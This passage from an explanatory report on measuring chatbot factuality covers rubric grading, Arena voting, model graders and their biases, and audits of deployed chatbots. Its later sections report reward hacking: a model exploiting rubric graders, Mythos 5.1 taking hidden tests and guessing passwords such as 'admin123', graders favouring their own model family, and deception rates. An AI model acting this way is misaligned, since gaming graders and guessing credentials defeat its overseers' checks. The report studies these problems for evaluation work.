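The effect can be far larger when a developer uses rubrics as a training reward. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the South Korean company NAVER, compares two ways of doing this for a medical model. In one, a model grader checked each criterion separately and software added up the points. In the other, the grader read the whole rubric and gave a single score. On HealthBench Hard, the model trained with the first method scored 56.2 before the length adjustment and 3.8 after it, while the model trained with the second scored 50.5 and 31.9. The first model's replies had grown to about twice the length of the second's. At OpenAI's rate, its deduction of about 52 points implies an average reply of roughly 8,700 characters, or several pages.

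NAVER chose the single-score method, but its finished model still scored 51.5 on HealthBench Hard before adjustment for length, compared with 34.2 for GPT-6 Astra. The two companies used different graders, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Adjusting for length also changed the ranking of the models in NAVER's own comparison.

Training a model with rubrics doesn't always make its replies longer. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), a model's replies averaged 683 tokens before it was trained with a general set of health criteria and 364 tokens afterward.

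#### Is a linear penalty fair?

The argument for the length penalty is that it removes an easy way to raise a score. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* reports that HealthBench Professional's developers estimated how scores change with verbosity, so the penalty has some basis in measurement.

A link between length and score doesn't show that graders reward padding. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese exams and found that longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.7. But models that wrote more overall did not score higher. The longer answers to a question seem to have scored higher because they were more complete, so a length penalty would have marked them down for completeness. Exam questions have official answers, though, so padding may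 raise scores more in a health conversation.

Moving the 2,000-character starting point adds or subtracts the same number of points for every model on a test, so the ranking stays the same. Changing the rate can alter the ranking. Astra overtakes Terra on HealthBench at any rate above about 1.7 points per 500 characters, and OpenAI uses 2.99.

The linear length adjustment only crudely reflects what readers want, because it deducts the same amount for 500 extra characters in a discharge summary as in a reply to a yes-or-no question. It would also give a blank reply 15.7 points on HealthBench Hard, nearly half of Astra's score. The adjustment seems to me a reasonable guard against padding when comparing models whose replies are similar in length, but a poor guide to the quality of any one reply. OpenAI also publishes the unadjusted score and the average length, so readers can apply a different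 deduction rate.

### Public voting

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, relies on votes from the public rather than experts. A visitor to the site types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for each opponent's strength. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests. The site opened in 2023 and quickly became the most influential ranking of chatbots, partly because real people keep submitting new prompts.

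*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that Arena's policies favoured a few large companies. It analysed data on 2 million contests and 243 models, and found that some developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

Choosing the highest-rated of several privately tested versions inflates its rating even if the versions are equally good. If chance shifts each version's rating with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 ratings will be about 20 points too high on average. Votes cast after the release would gradually reduce the error. Private testing can also help a developer find a version that really is better.

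Large companies also received more of the Arena data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together got 29.7%. When the researchers raised the share of this data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises the related concern that models may become too closely fitted to the formats and topics popular on the site.

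Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on Arena. They acknowledge this, and say that Cohere's questions partly prompted the organisers to publish their testing policy in December 2024, with a commitment to show models at consistent rates. After the paper came out, the organisers disputed its analysis and argued that submitting more models for testing isn't unfair to other developers. This argument is a better reply to the complaint about access than to the one about hidden results, because selective publication biases a ranking even if every company is free to do it.

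Even a perfectly fair vote would be weak evidence of accuracy. People often ask a chatbot about things they don't know, so they can't tell a correct date from an invented one. Checking claims is slow, as it was for HalluHard's two graduate students, and few users will make that effort before voting. Votes are more informative when users can judge the result directly, for example by running code.

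### What experts and rubrics miss

Experts can overlook errors too. GDPval's graders spent a little over an hour comparing products that would take about seven hours to make, so they had little time to recheck every figure. Their task didn't require it either, since they only had to pick the better product. High agreement between graders wouldn't reveal missed errors, because two experts can miss the same error and still agree. Evaluators could measure how many errors graders miss by planting known ones in some of the documents.

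Rubrics can miss factual errors because their writers can't list every false statement a model might make. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and science rubrics. Strong model graders rated the trained version higher when they used the rubric, but rated the original higher when they judged overall quality without it. The trained version's answers were more complete but less factually correct, relevant and concise. The result shows how a rubric score can rise while the number of errors grows, but all the judges were models, so human experts still need to confirm it.

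Repeating expert comparisons is expensive. GDPval uses 1,980 judgments per model, and each takes over an hour, so they would take about 2,000 hours if experts made them separately. Patwardhan and colleagues put the average cost of an expert's first review of a task at $86, so the total could be as much as $170,000 per model. Because developers now release new models every few weeks, many use model graders instead.

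The choice of tasks also limits what the scores mean. GDPval leaves out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, private data, specialist software or conversations with colleagues. Experts rated 89% of its tasks as well specified, but in real jobs people often have to find out what the client wants. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length by removing background and instructions, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context.

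HealthBench's physicians disagreed with each other twice as often when grading conversations that lacked information. An evaluator who fills in the missing details will get more consistent grades, but can no longer test whether the model would have asked for them.

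## Language models as graders

A model grader, also called LLM-as-a-judge, is much cheaper than a group of experts, but evaluators have to find out how often it is wrong and whether its mistakes favour some models over others.

### How evaluators set up a grader

A model grader is usually an ordinary language model whose prompt contains the question, the answer to grade and instructions on what to look for. Evaluators can use the same model to grade answers to a history quiz and to score medical answers against a rubric by changing the instructions.

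Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, describe three designs:

| Design | What the grader sees | What it returns | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | A question and two answers | A preference or a tie | The number of pairs grows quickly |
| Single-answer grading | A question and one answer | A score, such as 7 out of 10 | Small differences are easy to miss |
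| Reference-guided grading | A reference solution as well | A preference, a score or a label | Someone has to supply the reference |

Comparing every pair of models takes 15 match-ups for six models and 435 for 30. Single-answer grading, which scores each answer separately, avoids this growth, but its scores may shift when evaluators switch graders.

The grader may also get a rubric, source documents or web search, and what it can judge depends largely on which of these it has. Without any of them, it can only compare an answer with what it learned in training, so it will tend to accept errors that it would have made itself.

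### Why even short answers need a grader

Even when answers are only one to five words long, a language model grader can give a very different score from a program that looks for the reference answer in the reply. Jain and colleagues scored the same replies to their questions about India both ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 86.9% of the English questions right when Gemma 3 12B was the grader, but 62.0% when the exact reference answer had to appear in the reply.

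Much of the gap comes from correct answers that are worded differently from the answer key. "Chhatrapati Shivaji Maharaj" and "Shivaji Raje Bhosle" are both correct names for the founder of the Maratha Empire, but a text search accepts only the one in the key. Some of the gap could also come from a lenient grader. The six models ranked in almost the same order under both methods, so a text search was good enough to rank them but not to estimate how often they were right.

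A text search cannot determine whether a passage supports a claim or whether a reply meets a physician's criterion. Claim checks and rubric scores therefore depend on model graders even more than short-answer tests do.

### MT-Bench

Zheng and colleagues made the first systematic study of model graders. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories, such as writing, mathematics and coding, each with a follow-up question. Six models answered them. GPT-4 then compared the answers in pairs, as did 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes. For the first question in each conversation, agreement was:

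| | Clear preferences only | Including ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 85% | 66% |
| Two people | 81% | 63% |
| Two random graders | 50% | 33% |

The 85% figure leaves out ties and cases in which GPT-4 changed its verdict after the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. Together these made up 36% of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people.

Agreement also rose with the difference in quality between the models being compared, from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The grader is therefore least reliable when a developer uses it to check whether a new model is slightly better than the last one.

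MT-Bench measured which answer people preferred, combining accuracy, relevance and creativity in one vote. When people disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its explanation. These people called the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 could help people make better judgments, but a fluent explanation may also persuade people whether or not it is right.

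### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is easy to understand but can make a poor grader look good. If 95 of 100 answers are correct, a grader that passes every answer without reading it will agree with a careful expert 95% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

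A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The grader that passes everything has a kappa of 0.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of questions about legislation, compared a model grader with people on GPT-4o's answers:

| | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Grader: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
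| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The grader and the people agreed on 61.2 + 27.1 = 88.3% of the answers. If both had assigned their ratings at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed 0.621 × 0.720 + 0.379 × 0.280 = 55.3% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553), or about 0.74. Two of the researchers rated the answers independently and had a kappa of 0.88 with each other.

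Neither number shows whether the grader was too strict or too lenient. It was too strict, often rejecting answers that were consistent with the facts but lacked detail. As a result, it put GPT-4o's accuracy at 62%, ten points lower than human graders did.

### Agreement on facts and on overall quality

Some language models now agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) used 1,994 items with three human ratings each. The average kappa between two people was 0.80, while GPT-4.5 reached 0.81 and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.77.

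Results are less encouraging in specialist work, particularly on facts. *AppellateGen* (2026) tests whether models can write the judgments of appeal courts. Four legal experts reviewed 50 cases, and the researchers measured how similarly the experts and the model grader ranked the results, with 1 meaning the same order:

| Quality graded | Rank correlation with experts |
|---|---|
| Consistency of the verdict | 0.77 |
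| Logical reasoning | 0.71 |
| Application of the law | 0.63 |
| Consistency of the facts | 0.45 |

A high correlation doesn't rule out a lenient grader, because adding two points to every score leaves the order unchanged.

*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of a chatbot that answers students' questions about policies, found a similar weakness. GPT-5.4 graded the answers from 0 to 2 for groundedness (agreement with the retrieved documents) and for correctness. Its agreement with the human raters, measured by kappa, was 0.40 for groundedness but only 0.14 for correctness. It also gave higher correctness scores than the human raters did, averaging 1.44 compared with their 1.24. GPT-5.4 saw the passages the chatbot had retrieved, which are the right evidence for judging groundedness but may not show whether an answer is correct if the chatbot retrieved the wrong ones. The average groundedness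 scores differed by only 0.035 despite the kappa of 0.40, which shows that close averages can hide a lot of disagreement about individual answers.

Models also got weak results when grading legal explanations. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) asked models to judge whether selected passages explained the outcome of cases at the European Court of Human Rights. Most had a kappa of 0.2 to 0.4 with one legal expert, but the sample of 30 documents was too small for reliable figures. The models often disagreed with one another as well.

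Factual answers are sometimes easy to grade. SimpleQA's grader was almost always right because it had a short reference answer to compare with each reply. A high agreement rate on such a test is poor evidence that the same grader can check a legal judgment.

### Known biases

#### Order

Zheng and colleagues generated two similar answers to each MT-Bench question by running GPT-3.5 twice, then had model graders compare each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, favoured whichever answer came first in 30% and the second in 5%. An early Claude model favoured the first answer in 75% of cases. The test was deliberately hard, and even people might have been unable to choose between some of the pairs.

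The usual remedy for position bias is to grade each pair of answers in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. This stops either position from having an advantage, but it doubles the number of gradings and turns every inconsistent verdict into a tie. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5% at four times the cost, though a more consistent grader isn't necessarily more accurate.

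#### Length

To test whether graders reward padding, the researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the new list before the original. GPT-3.5 and the early Claude model each preferred the padded version for 21 answers, while GPT-4 preferred it for two. OpenAI adjusts HealthBench scores for length to address the same problem, but the adjustment corrects for it only on average.

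#### Style

Training a model on a few thousand good conversations can raise the grades another model gives it much more than it raises its knowledge. Zheng and colleagues compared LLaMA-7B, a base model, with a version trained on about 3,000 selected conversations. GPT-4 gave the base model's MT-Bench answers an average grade of 2.7 out of 10, and the trained version's answers 6.0. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, the score rose only from 35.2% to 37.3%.

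The researchers attribute this to a style that GPT-4 rates highly. Part of the gain must be real, because a base model is bad at conversation and most people would find the trained version more useful. A confident tone is probably part of that style, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of tone.

#### The grader's own family

On MT-Bench, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and an early Claude model gave its own answers a win rate about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers. Zheng and colleagues drew no conclusion about whether models favour their own answers when grading, because they had little data and the graders also favoured some other models.

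Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts differently when told that Claude produced them. The model graded transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, such as misleading output or unauthorized actions, and was told that either Claude or another company's model had produced them. It scored the same transcripts 0.1 points higher on a ten-point scale when told that Claude was responsible. It was the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias of this kind.

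Because the transcripts were identical, the difference can't come from their quality. But the experiment measures only the effect of the label. A grader might still favour writing that resembles its own when nobody tells it who the author is, and hiding names wouldn't remove that bias.

Family bias could also explain a small reversal in Jain and colleagues' results. Their grader, Gemma 3 12B, scored Gemma 4 31B 2.1 points above GPT-5.4 Mini, while the exact text search put GPT-5.4 Mini ahead by 0.5 points. Gemma 4 31B may instead have worded its correct answers less like the answer key. Grading a sample with a model from a third company would help distinguish these explanations.

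### When errors are rare

A grader that is nearly always right can still be badly wrong about a model that seldom makes mistakes. Suppose that 1% of a model's claims are false, and that the grader judges 95% of both true and false claims correctly. For 10,000 claims, the results are:

| | Marked false | Marked true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| True claims | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
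| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The grader marks 5.9% of the claims as false, nearly six times the actual rate, and 84% of those claims are true. Halving the model's errors would lower the grader's rate only to about 5.5%.

#### The correction

The true rate can be recovered if two properties of the grader are known. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of false claims that it marks false. Its specificity, c, is the share of true claims that it marks true. If θ is the true rate of false claims, the reported rate is

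p = sθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

In the example, the formula gives (0.059 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.009 / 0.9, or 1%. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to model graders and add a confidence interval.

The grader's own verdicts can't reveal its sensitivity or specificity, so people have to label a sample of claims and compare their labels with the grader's. When errors are rare, small mistakes in the specificity have a large effect:

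| Assumed specificity | Corrected rate of false claims |
|---|---|
| 94% | −0.1% |
| 95% | 1.0% |
| 96% | 2.1% |

With 200 human-labelled true claims, the margin of error for the specificity would be about 3 percentage points either way, so the corrected rate of 1% would be almost meaningless.

#### Is the grader worth using?

People who label claims to correct a grader's estimate of the error rate could instead use those labels to estimate it directly. Lee and colleagues compared the precision of the two methods for the same number of human labels, assuming unlimited verdicts from the grader. For a grader that is right 95% of the time, the corrected estimate is more precise only if the true error rate is between about 6% and 94%. At a true error rate of 1%, a margin of error of half a percentage point would take about 9,000 human labels with the grader and about 1,500 without it.

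The correction still greatly improves on the raw score. In simulations with 200 human labels, Lee and colleagues found that the usual 95% interval around a grader's raw score almost never contained the true value, while the corrected interval did so about 95% of the time. They also tested seven graders on votes from Chatbot Arena. None was accurate enough to improve on using the human labels directly, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

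When a grader misses most errors, the formula adjusts the reported error rate upward instead. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader that caught about a fifth of the defects in an AI agent's conversations. If such a grader reports defects in 10% of cases, the true rate could be roughly 29% to 56%, depending on how often it raises false alarms. A reported rate of zero is of very little use in estimating the true rate.

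#### Reusing one human sample

According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), evaluators can use one labeled sample to correct the scores of many models only if the grader is equally accurate on every model's answers. That assumption is doubtful for a grader biased toward certain styles, since it will accept more of the errors in answers written in those styles.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to decide which of 65,704 pairs of peer-review comments were similar. On a labelled sample, the model correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The sample contained no pairs in which people wrote both comments, so the researchers had to assume that the model's error rates were the same for those pairs.

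The correction treats human labels as the truth, so if the labelers share a misconception, the corrected score will reflect it even with more labels.

### Panels of graders

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed using a panel of different models instead of one grader. If three graders are each right 95% of the time, their errors are independent and the majority decides, the panel would be right 99.3% of the time. In the example with 1% false claims, it would report 1.7% false claims, compared with 5.9% for a single grader.

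But if all three graders made the same mistakes, the panel would still report 5.9%. Graders on real panels probably share some mistakes but not all, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text. Evaluators can measure the overlap by checking how often the graders are wrong about the same items in a human-labelled sample.

### Grading a more knowledgeable model

A grader can be misled by a wrong answer even when it could solve the problem itself. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a grader on ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 cases. The number fell to 6 when GPT-4 had to solve the problem before grading, but it often copied the mistake in the answer it was reading. The number fell to 3 when GPT-4 solved the problem separately and then received its own solution as a reference.

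Having a grader write its own reference answer first works only for problems it can solve. For harder ones, the reference has to come from a person, a document or a stronger model. *JudgeBench* (2024) tested graders on pairs of answers in which one was objectively correct. GPT-4o, prompted to write its own answer first, picked the correct one 56.6% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Graders have since become much stronger, but they also have to grade much stronger models.

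One proposed solution is debate, in which two models argue for different answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between more persuasive models led judges to more truthful answers. The debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't read in full. It is harder to see how debate would help with a fact that no available document settles.

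Developers can also avoid the problem by giving the grader an easier task, such as checking whether a cited page supports a claim. If the grader can open the page, this takes much less knowledge than deciding whether the claim is true.

### Training against a grader

Many developers also use graders' scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers, the grader scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the grader gives long answers slightly higher scores, each round of training makes long answers a little more likely, so a small bias can have a large effect on the finished model. For example, one grading method led NAVER's medical model to produce overlong replies.

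In 2024, researchers showed that a fixed reply that ignored the question could achieve high win rates on automatic benchmarks graded by language models. If a model learns to exploit its grader in a similar way during training, its score will rise while its answers get worse. A final test with the same grader won't reveal the problem, so the developer needs a different grader or human experts for that test.

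Models sometimes mention being graded while they work. Anthropic counted how often Mythos 5.1 did so in training tasks with no mention of grading in the prompt. At the start of reinforcement learning, it mentioned a grader in most of the longer coding tasks, and the rate stayed fairly constant. In tasks meant to teach good behaviour, the rate was about 5% at the end of training. These figures include mentions of graders that are ordinary programs, and Anthropic thinks that in most cases the model was not trying to exploit the grader.

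Actual cheating was rewarded much less often. In a large group of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 earned a reward by obtaining answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials in about 0.06% of attempts, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 counted these cases, so the rare-error problem applies here too. A false-alarm rate of one in 2,000 would account for most of the 0.06%. The comparison between models is more trustworthy than the rate itself if Opus 4.8 makes similar errors on each model's attempts.

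The worst problems were in tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen. Some tasks showed a login page but gave no password, and training rewarded the model for guessing common ones such as "admin123". In a later test with login pages in other computer environments, Mythos 5.1 tried to guess the credentials every time. Anthropic concluded that about half of its computer-use environments either rewarded cheating or made it possible, and temporarily removed them from future training.

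Anthropic had checked new environments for such loopholes beforehand, but the older models it used weren't capable enough to find them. It has since found that weaker models can discover more of the loopholes when given much more computing time and better instructions.

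## Evidence from real conversations and public use

Benchmarks cover the questions evaluators thought to ask. Real users also send vague requests, add follow-up questions and ask about recent changes. Developers therefore test new models on conversations people had with earlier ones, and outside organizations test the finished products by asking them questions. A few errors also become public because someone relied on them, most visibly in court.

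### Replaying past conversations

To replay a conversation, a developer first removes names and other identifying details. It then cuts the conversation off just before one of the assistant's replies and gives the earlier part to the new model, which writes its own reply. A grader checks that reply for false claims. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes a grader that is a language model with web access.

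This method tests one reply at a time, because the user's next message responded to the old model and may make no sense after the new model's reply. Old conversations also go out of date. For example, the correct answer to a question about a country's leader may have changed since the user asked it.

An A/B test, in which different users get different models, avoids both problems. OpenAI ran one with GPT-5.2 Thinking before its release and used software to check the model's reasoning for signs of deception, which included invented facts and citations. The drawback is that real users are exposed to the unreleased model's errors.

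Developers can test a model by replaying past work tasks as well as past conversations. OpenAI simulated how GPT-6 Astra would handle more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI treats this result mainly as evidence about its own use of the model, since customers' tasks differ.

### Ordinary samples and difficult ones

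A random sample of conversations can estimate how often users get a wrong answer, but it is an inefficient way to compare two good models. If a model makes a serious error in 1% of conversations, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten such errors, too few to show whether the next version is slightly better. Developers therefore also collect conversations in which earlier models did badly. These conversations contain many more errors, but their error rate can't be used to estimate how often errors occur in ordinary use.

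OpenAI's deception figures for GPT-5.2 show how much the sample matters:

| Sample | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompts like those that had led to deception before | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Questions about a missing image | 34.1% | 54.0% |
| The same, with a strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% |

GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5.1 on both samples based on real traffic but worse on both image tests. For the image tests, OpenAI deleted the images and counted any attempt to answer as a failure. Some prompts allowed only a whole number as the answer, so the model could not report that the image was missing without breaking the instruction. The last row is more relevant than the first for a company whose software accepts only numbers from the model.

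A sample of conversations can represent only the product it came from. ChatGPT conversations may have little in common with the questions that hospital or bank staff ask the same model. An average error rate over all conversations can also hide a high error rate in a subject that few users ask about.

### OpenAI's error rates in 2025

For the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI reported two error rates on ChatGPT traffic. One is the share of all claims that are false, and the other is the share of answers with at least one major false claim. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of the results, also gives the number of correct claims per answer:

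| Model | False claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

OpenAI describes gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3. The last column helps show whether a model made fewer errors because its answers contained fewer claims. That could explain part of gpt-5-main's improvement, since its answers contained about 13% fewer correct claims than GPT-4o's. It can't explain much of gpt-5-thinking's improvement over o3, because the share of answers with a major error fell by more than three quarters while the number of correct claims barely changed.

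In December 2025, OpenAI reported the same two measures for GPT-5.2. The news site Aigazine gives these figures from the new system card, shown here with the August result for GPT-5 Thinking:

| Model | System card | False claims | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | August | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | December | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | December | 1.5% | 8.8% |
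| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5 Thinking appears in both system cards. From the first to the second, its share of false claims fell by about three quarters, while its share of answers with a major error rose by half. An updated version of the model that wrote much longer answers could produce this pattern, but so could a change in the prompts, the grader or the definition of a major error. Comparing GPT-5's 4.8% from August with GPT-5.2's 5.8% from December makes the newer model look worse, although it did better than GPT-5 when OpenAI tested them together.

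OpenAI describes GPT-5.2 Thinking as on par with its predecessors or slightly better, while Aigazine calls the December result one of the biggest improvements in the GPT-5 series. The grader's own mistakes also matter at such low rates, since wrongly rejecting one true claim in 200 would account for more than half of the 0.8%.

The rate also depends on whether the model can browse the web. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a commentary that draws on Mashable's coverage, quotes a hallucination rate of 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and a lower rate with browsing. News reports about one system card can therefore give the same model a hallucination rate of 0.8%, 5.8% or 10.9%.

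### From false claims to faulty answers

A low error rate per claim can still mean that many answers contain an error. If 1% of claims are false and errors are independent, the chance that an answer with 20 claims contains at least one false claim is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18.2%.

For an answer with five claims it is 4.9%, and for a report with 50 claims it is 39.5%.

However, errors within an answer are often linked. At the same 1% rate, 100 answers with 20 claims each contain 20 false claims. These could be spread over 20 answers or all be in one, so the share of answers with an error could be anywhere from 1% to 20%.

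In the August figures, gpt-5-thinking averaged 7.2 correct claims per answer and 4.5% of its claims were false, which implies about 7.5 claims per answer. If every answer had that many claims and errors were independent, about 29% of answers would contain a false claim. OpenAI found a major error in only 4.8% of answers. Some of the gap must come from minor errors, which the answer-level measure ignores, and some probably comes from several errors occurring in the same answer. The published figures don't show how much each contributes.

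### Conversations that users flagged

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI switched to de-identified conversations that users of its earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. The idea goes back at least to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which describes how OpenAI collected real-world examples flagged as false, reviewed them and wrote factual versions where possible. On OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding false claims about the world.

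The Astra test measures whether the new reply contains any factual error and whether it repeats the error the user flagged. If the user flagged the wrong year for a treaty, a reply with the right year but the wrong signatories would count as an error only on the first measure. OpenAI reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was much less likely to repeat flagged errors. The gains were largest at very low reasoning settings.

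OpenAI expects these error rates to be much higher than those in ordinary use. Another reason they can't extend the 2025 series is that the earlier answer-level rate counted only major errors, while the new one counts any error. Astra could therefore have a higher rate than GPT-5.2 even if it were far more accurate.

Testing on flagged conversations can also favor a new model over an old one. Suppose two models each get 100 of the same 1,000 questions wrong, with no overlap, and always give the same answer to the same question. They are equally accurate, but if users flag the old model's 100 errors and the developer tests both models on those questions, the old model will score 0% and the new model 100%. OpenAI doesn't specify which earlier models its flagged conversations came from. If many came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the comparison exaggerates Astra's improvement. Using conversations flagged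 by users of another company's model would be fairer to both.

Users can flag only the errors they notice, so the sample probably contains too few of the errors that are hardest for them to detect.

### Journalists grade answers about the news

According to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*, 45 BBC journalists graded answers from ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini and Perplexity to 100 questions about current events in December 2024. They assessed seven qualities, including accuracy, sourcing, impartiality and context, and found significant issues in 51% of the answers.

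In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published a larger study, run with 22 media organizations in several countries. TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* reports that 45% of the answers had significant problems. It also reports that the comparable BBC figure fell from 51% in the BBC's earlier study to 37% in the new one.

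An answer could count toward the 45% for poor sourcing or missing context even if every statement in it was true, so the figure is not a hallucination rate. About 20% of the answers had major accuracy problems. The German broadcaster DW, which took part, found significant issues in 53% of the answers to its own questions and accuracy problems in 29%.

One answer to a question from Deutsche Welle (DW) named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken office, and another named Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after Mark Rutte had replaced him. SimpleQA can't detect this kind of mistake because it excludes questions whose answers change.

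Journalists are well placed to notice a misleading summary of their own reporting, though broadcasters compete with AI assistants for readers. Grading human-written summaries by the same criteria would help show how strict those criteria are. The results are more than a year old, and developers have since replaced the models behind these products.

### The same questions every day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began a longer audit in 2026. Its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, according to Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. For the first report, they graded repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. Some of the questions were simple factual ones, and others concerned contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

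Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* sets out five criteria:

| Criterion | Example of what the graders look for |
|---|---|
| Factuality | Claims that are accurate and reflect the evidence |
| Transparency | Good sources and clear statements of uncertainty |
| Timeliness | Current information instead of old rules or figures |
| Consistency | The same substance on different days and in response to different wordings |
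| Civic responsibility | Balanced information on questions that matter to democracy |

Full Fact found that many answers were accurate and reliable, and that no chatbot repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated policies as current, or gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied in all four nations. Answers could also change from one day to the next, and in one case a chatbot stopped giving a coherent answer.

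*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) uses the term factual instability for answers that vary between prompts, runs or contexts. A model can have a low average error rate and still be unstable on particular questions. If a chatbot explains a benefit rule correctly on five days out of seven and incorrectly on the other two, an audit on a single day has a 71% chance of missing the problem. A daily audit can detect the change, but an outsider usually can't tell whether it came from random sampling, new search results or an update to the model.

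Ten weeks of repetition give a good picture of how chatbots handle those 22 questions, but much less information about other civic questions.

#### Testing the product people use

In a trial earlier in 2026, Full Fact tested how chatbots assess false claims and found dozens of major errors. According to Full Fact, OpenAI objected that the fact-checkers had used an API, a connection for software developers, instead of the ordinary ChatGPT product. Some prompts also contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves. Google objected that the test had used outdated Gemini models, and said Gemini consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them on its website.

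These objections are reasonable, because an app may have different instructions and search tools from the API. But Full Fact could not tell which model version people were using in the apps, which is a real obstacle for auditors. Even one company's products can differ. Which?, a British consumer organization, found that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, behaved differently from its Gemini chatbot. Auditing the app better reflects users' experience, but auditing through the API is easier to repeat, and the results of one cannot be assumed to apply to the other without a direct comparison.

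### Invented citations in court

In 2023, a judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers who had filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. The case, *Mata v. Avianca*, became the best-known example of a hallucination with legal consequences. Many similar cases followed, and Charlotin keeps a public database of them, *AI Hallucination Cases*.

Charlotin's database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, along with some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The count reached 1,502 on May 29, 2026. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that it was 2,334 by November 23.

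These cases resemble case reports in medicine. A report of a patient who had a seizure after taking a drug shows doctors what to look for, but not how many other patients took the drug safely. The court records likewise show what can go wrong:

- In one US appeal, a brief cited *Royer v. Nelson*, a case that existed only in ChatGPT's output.
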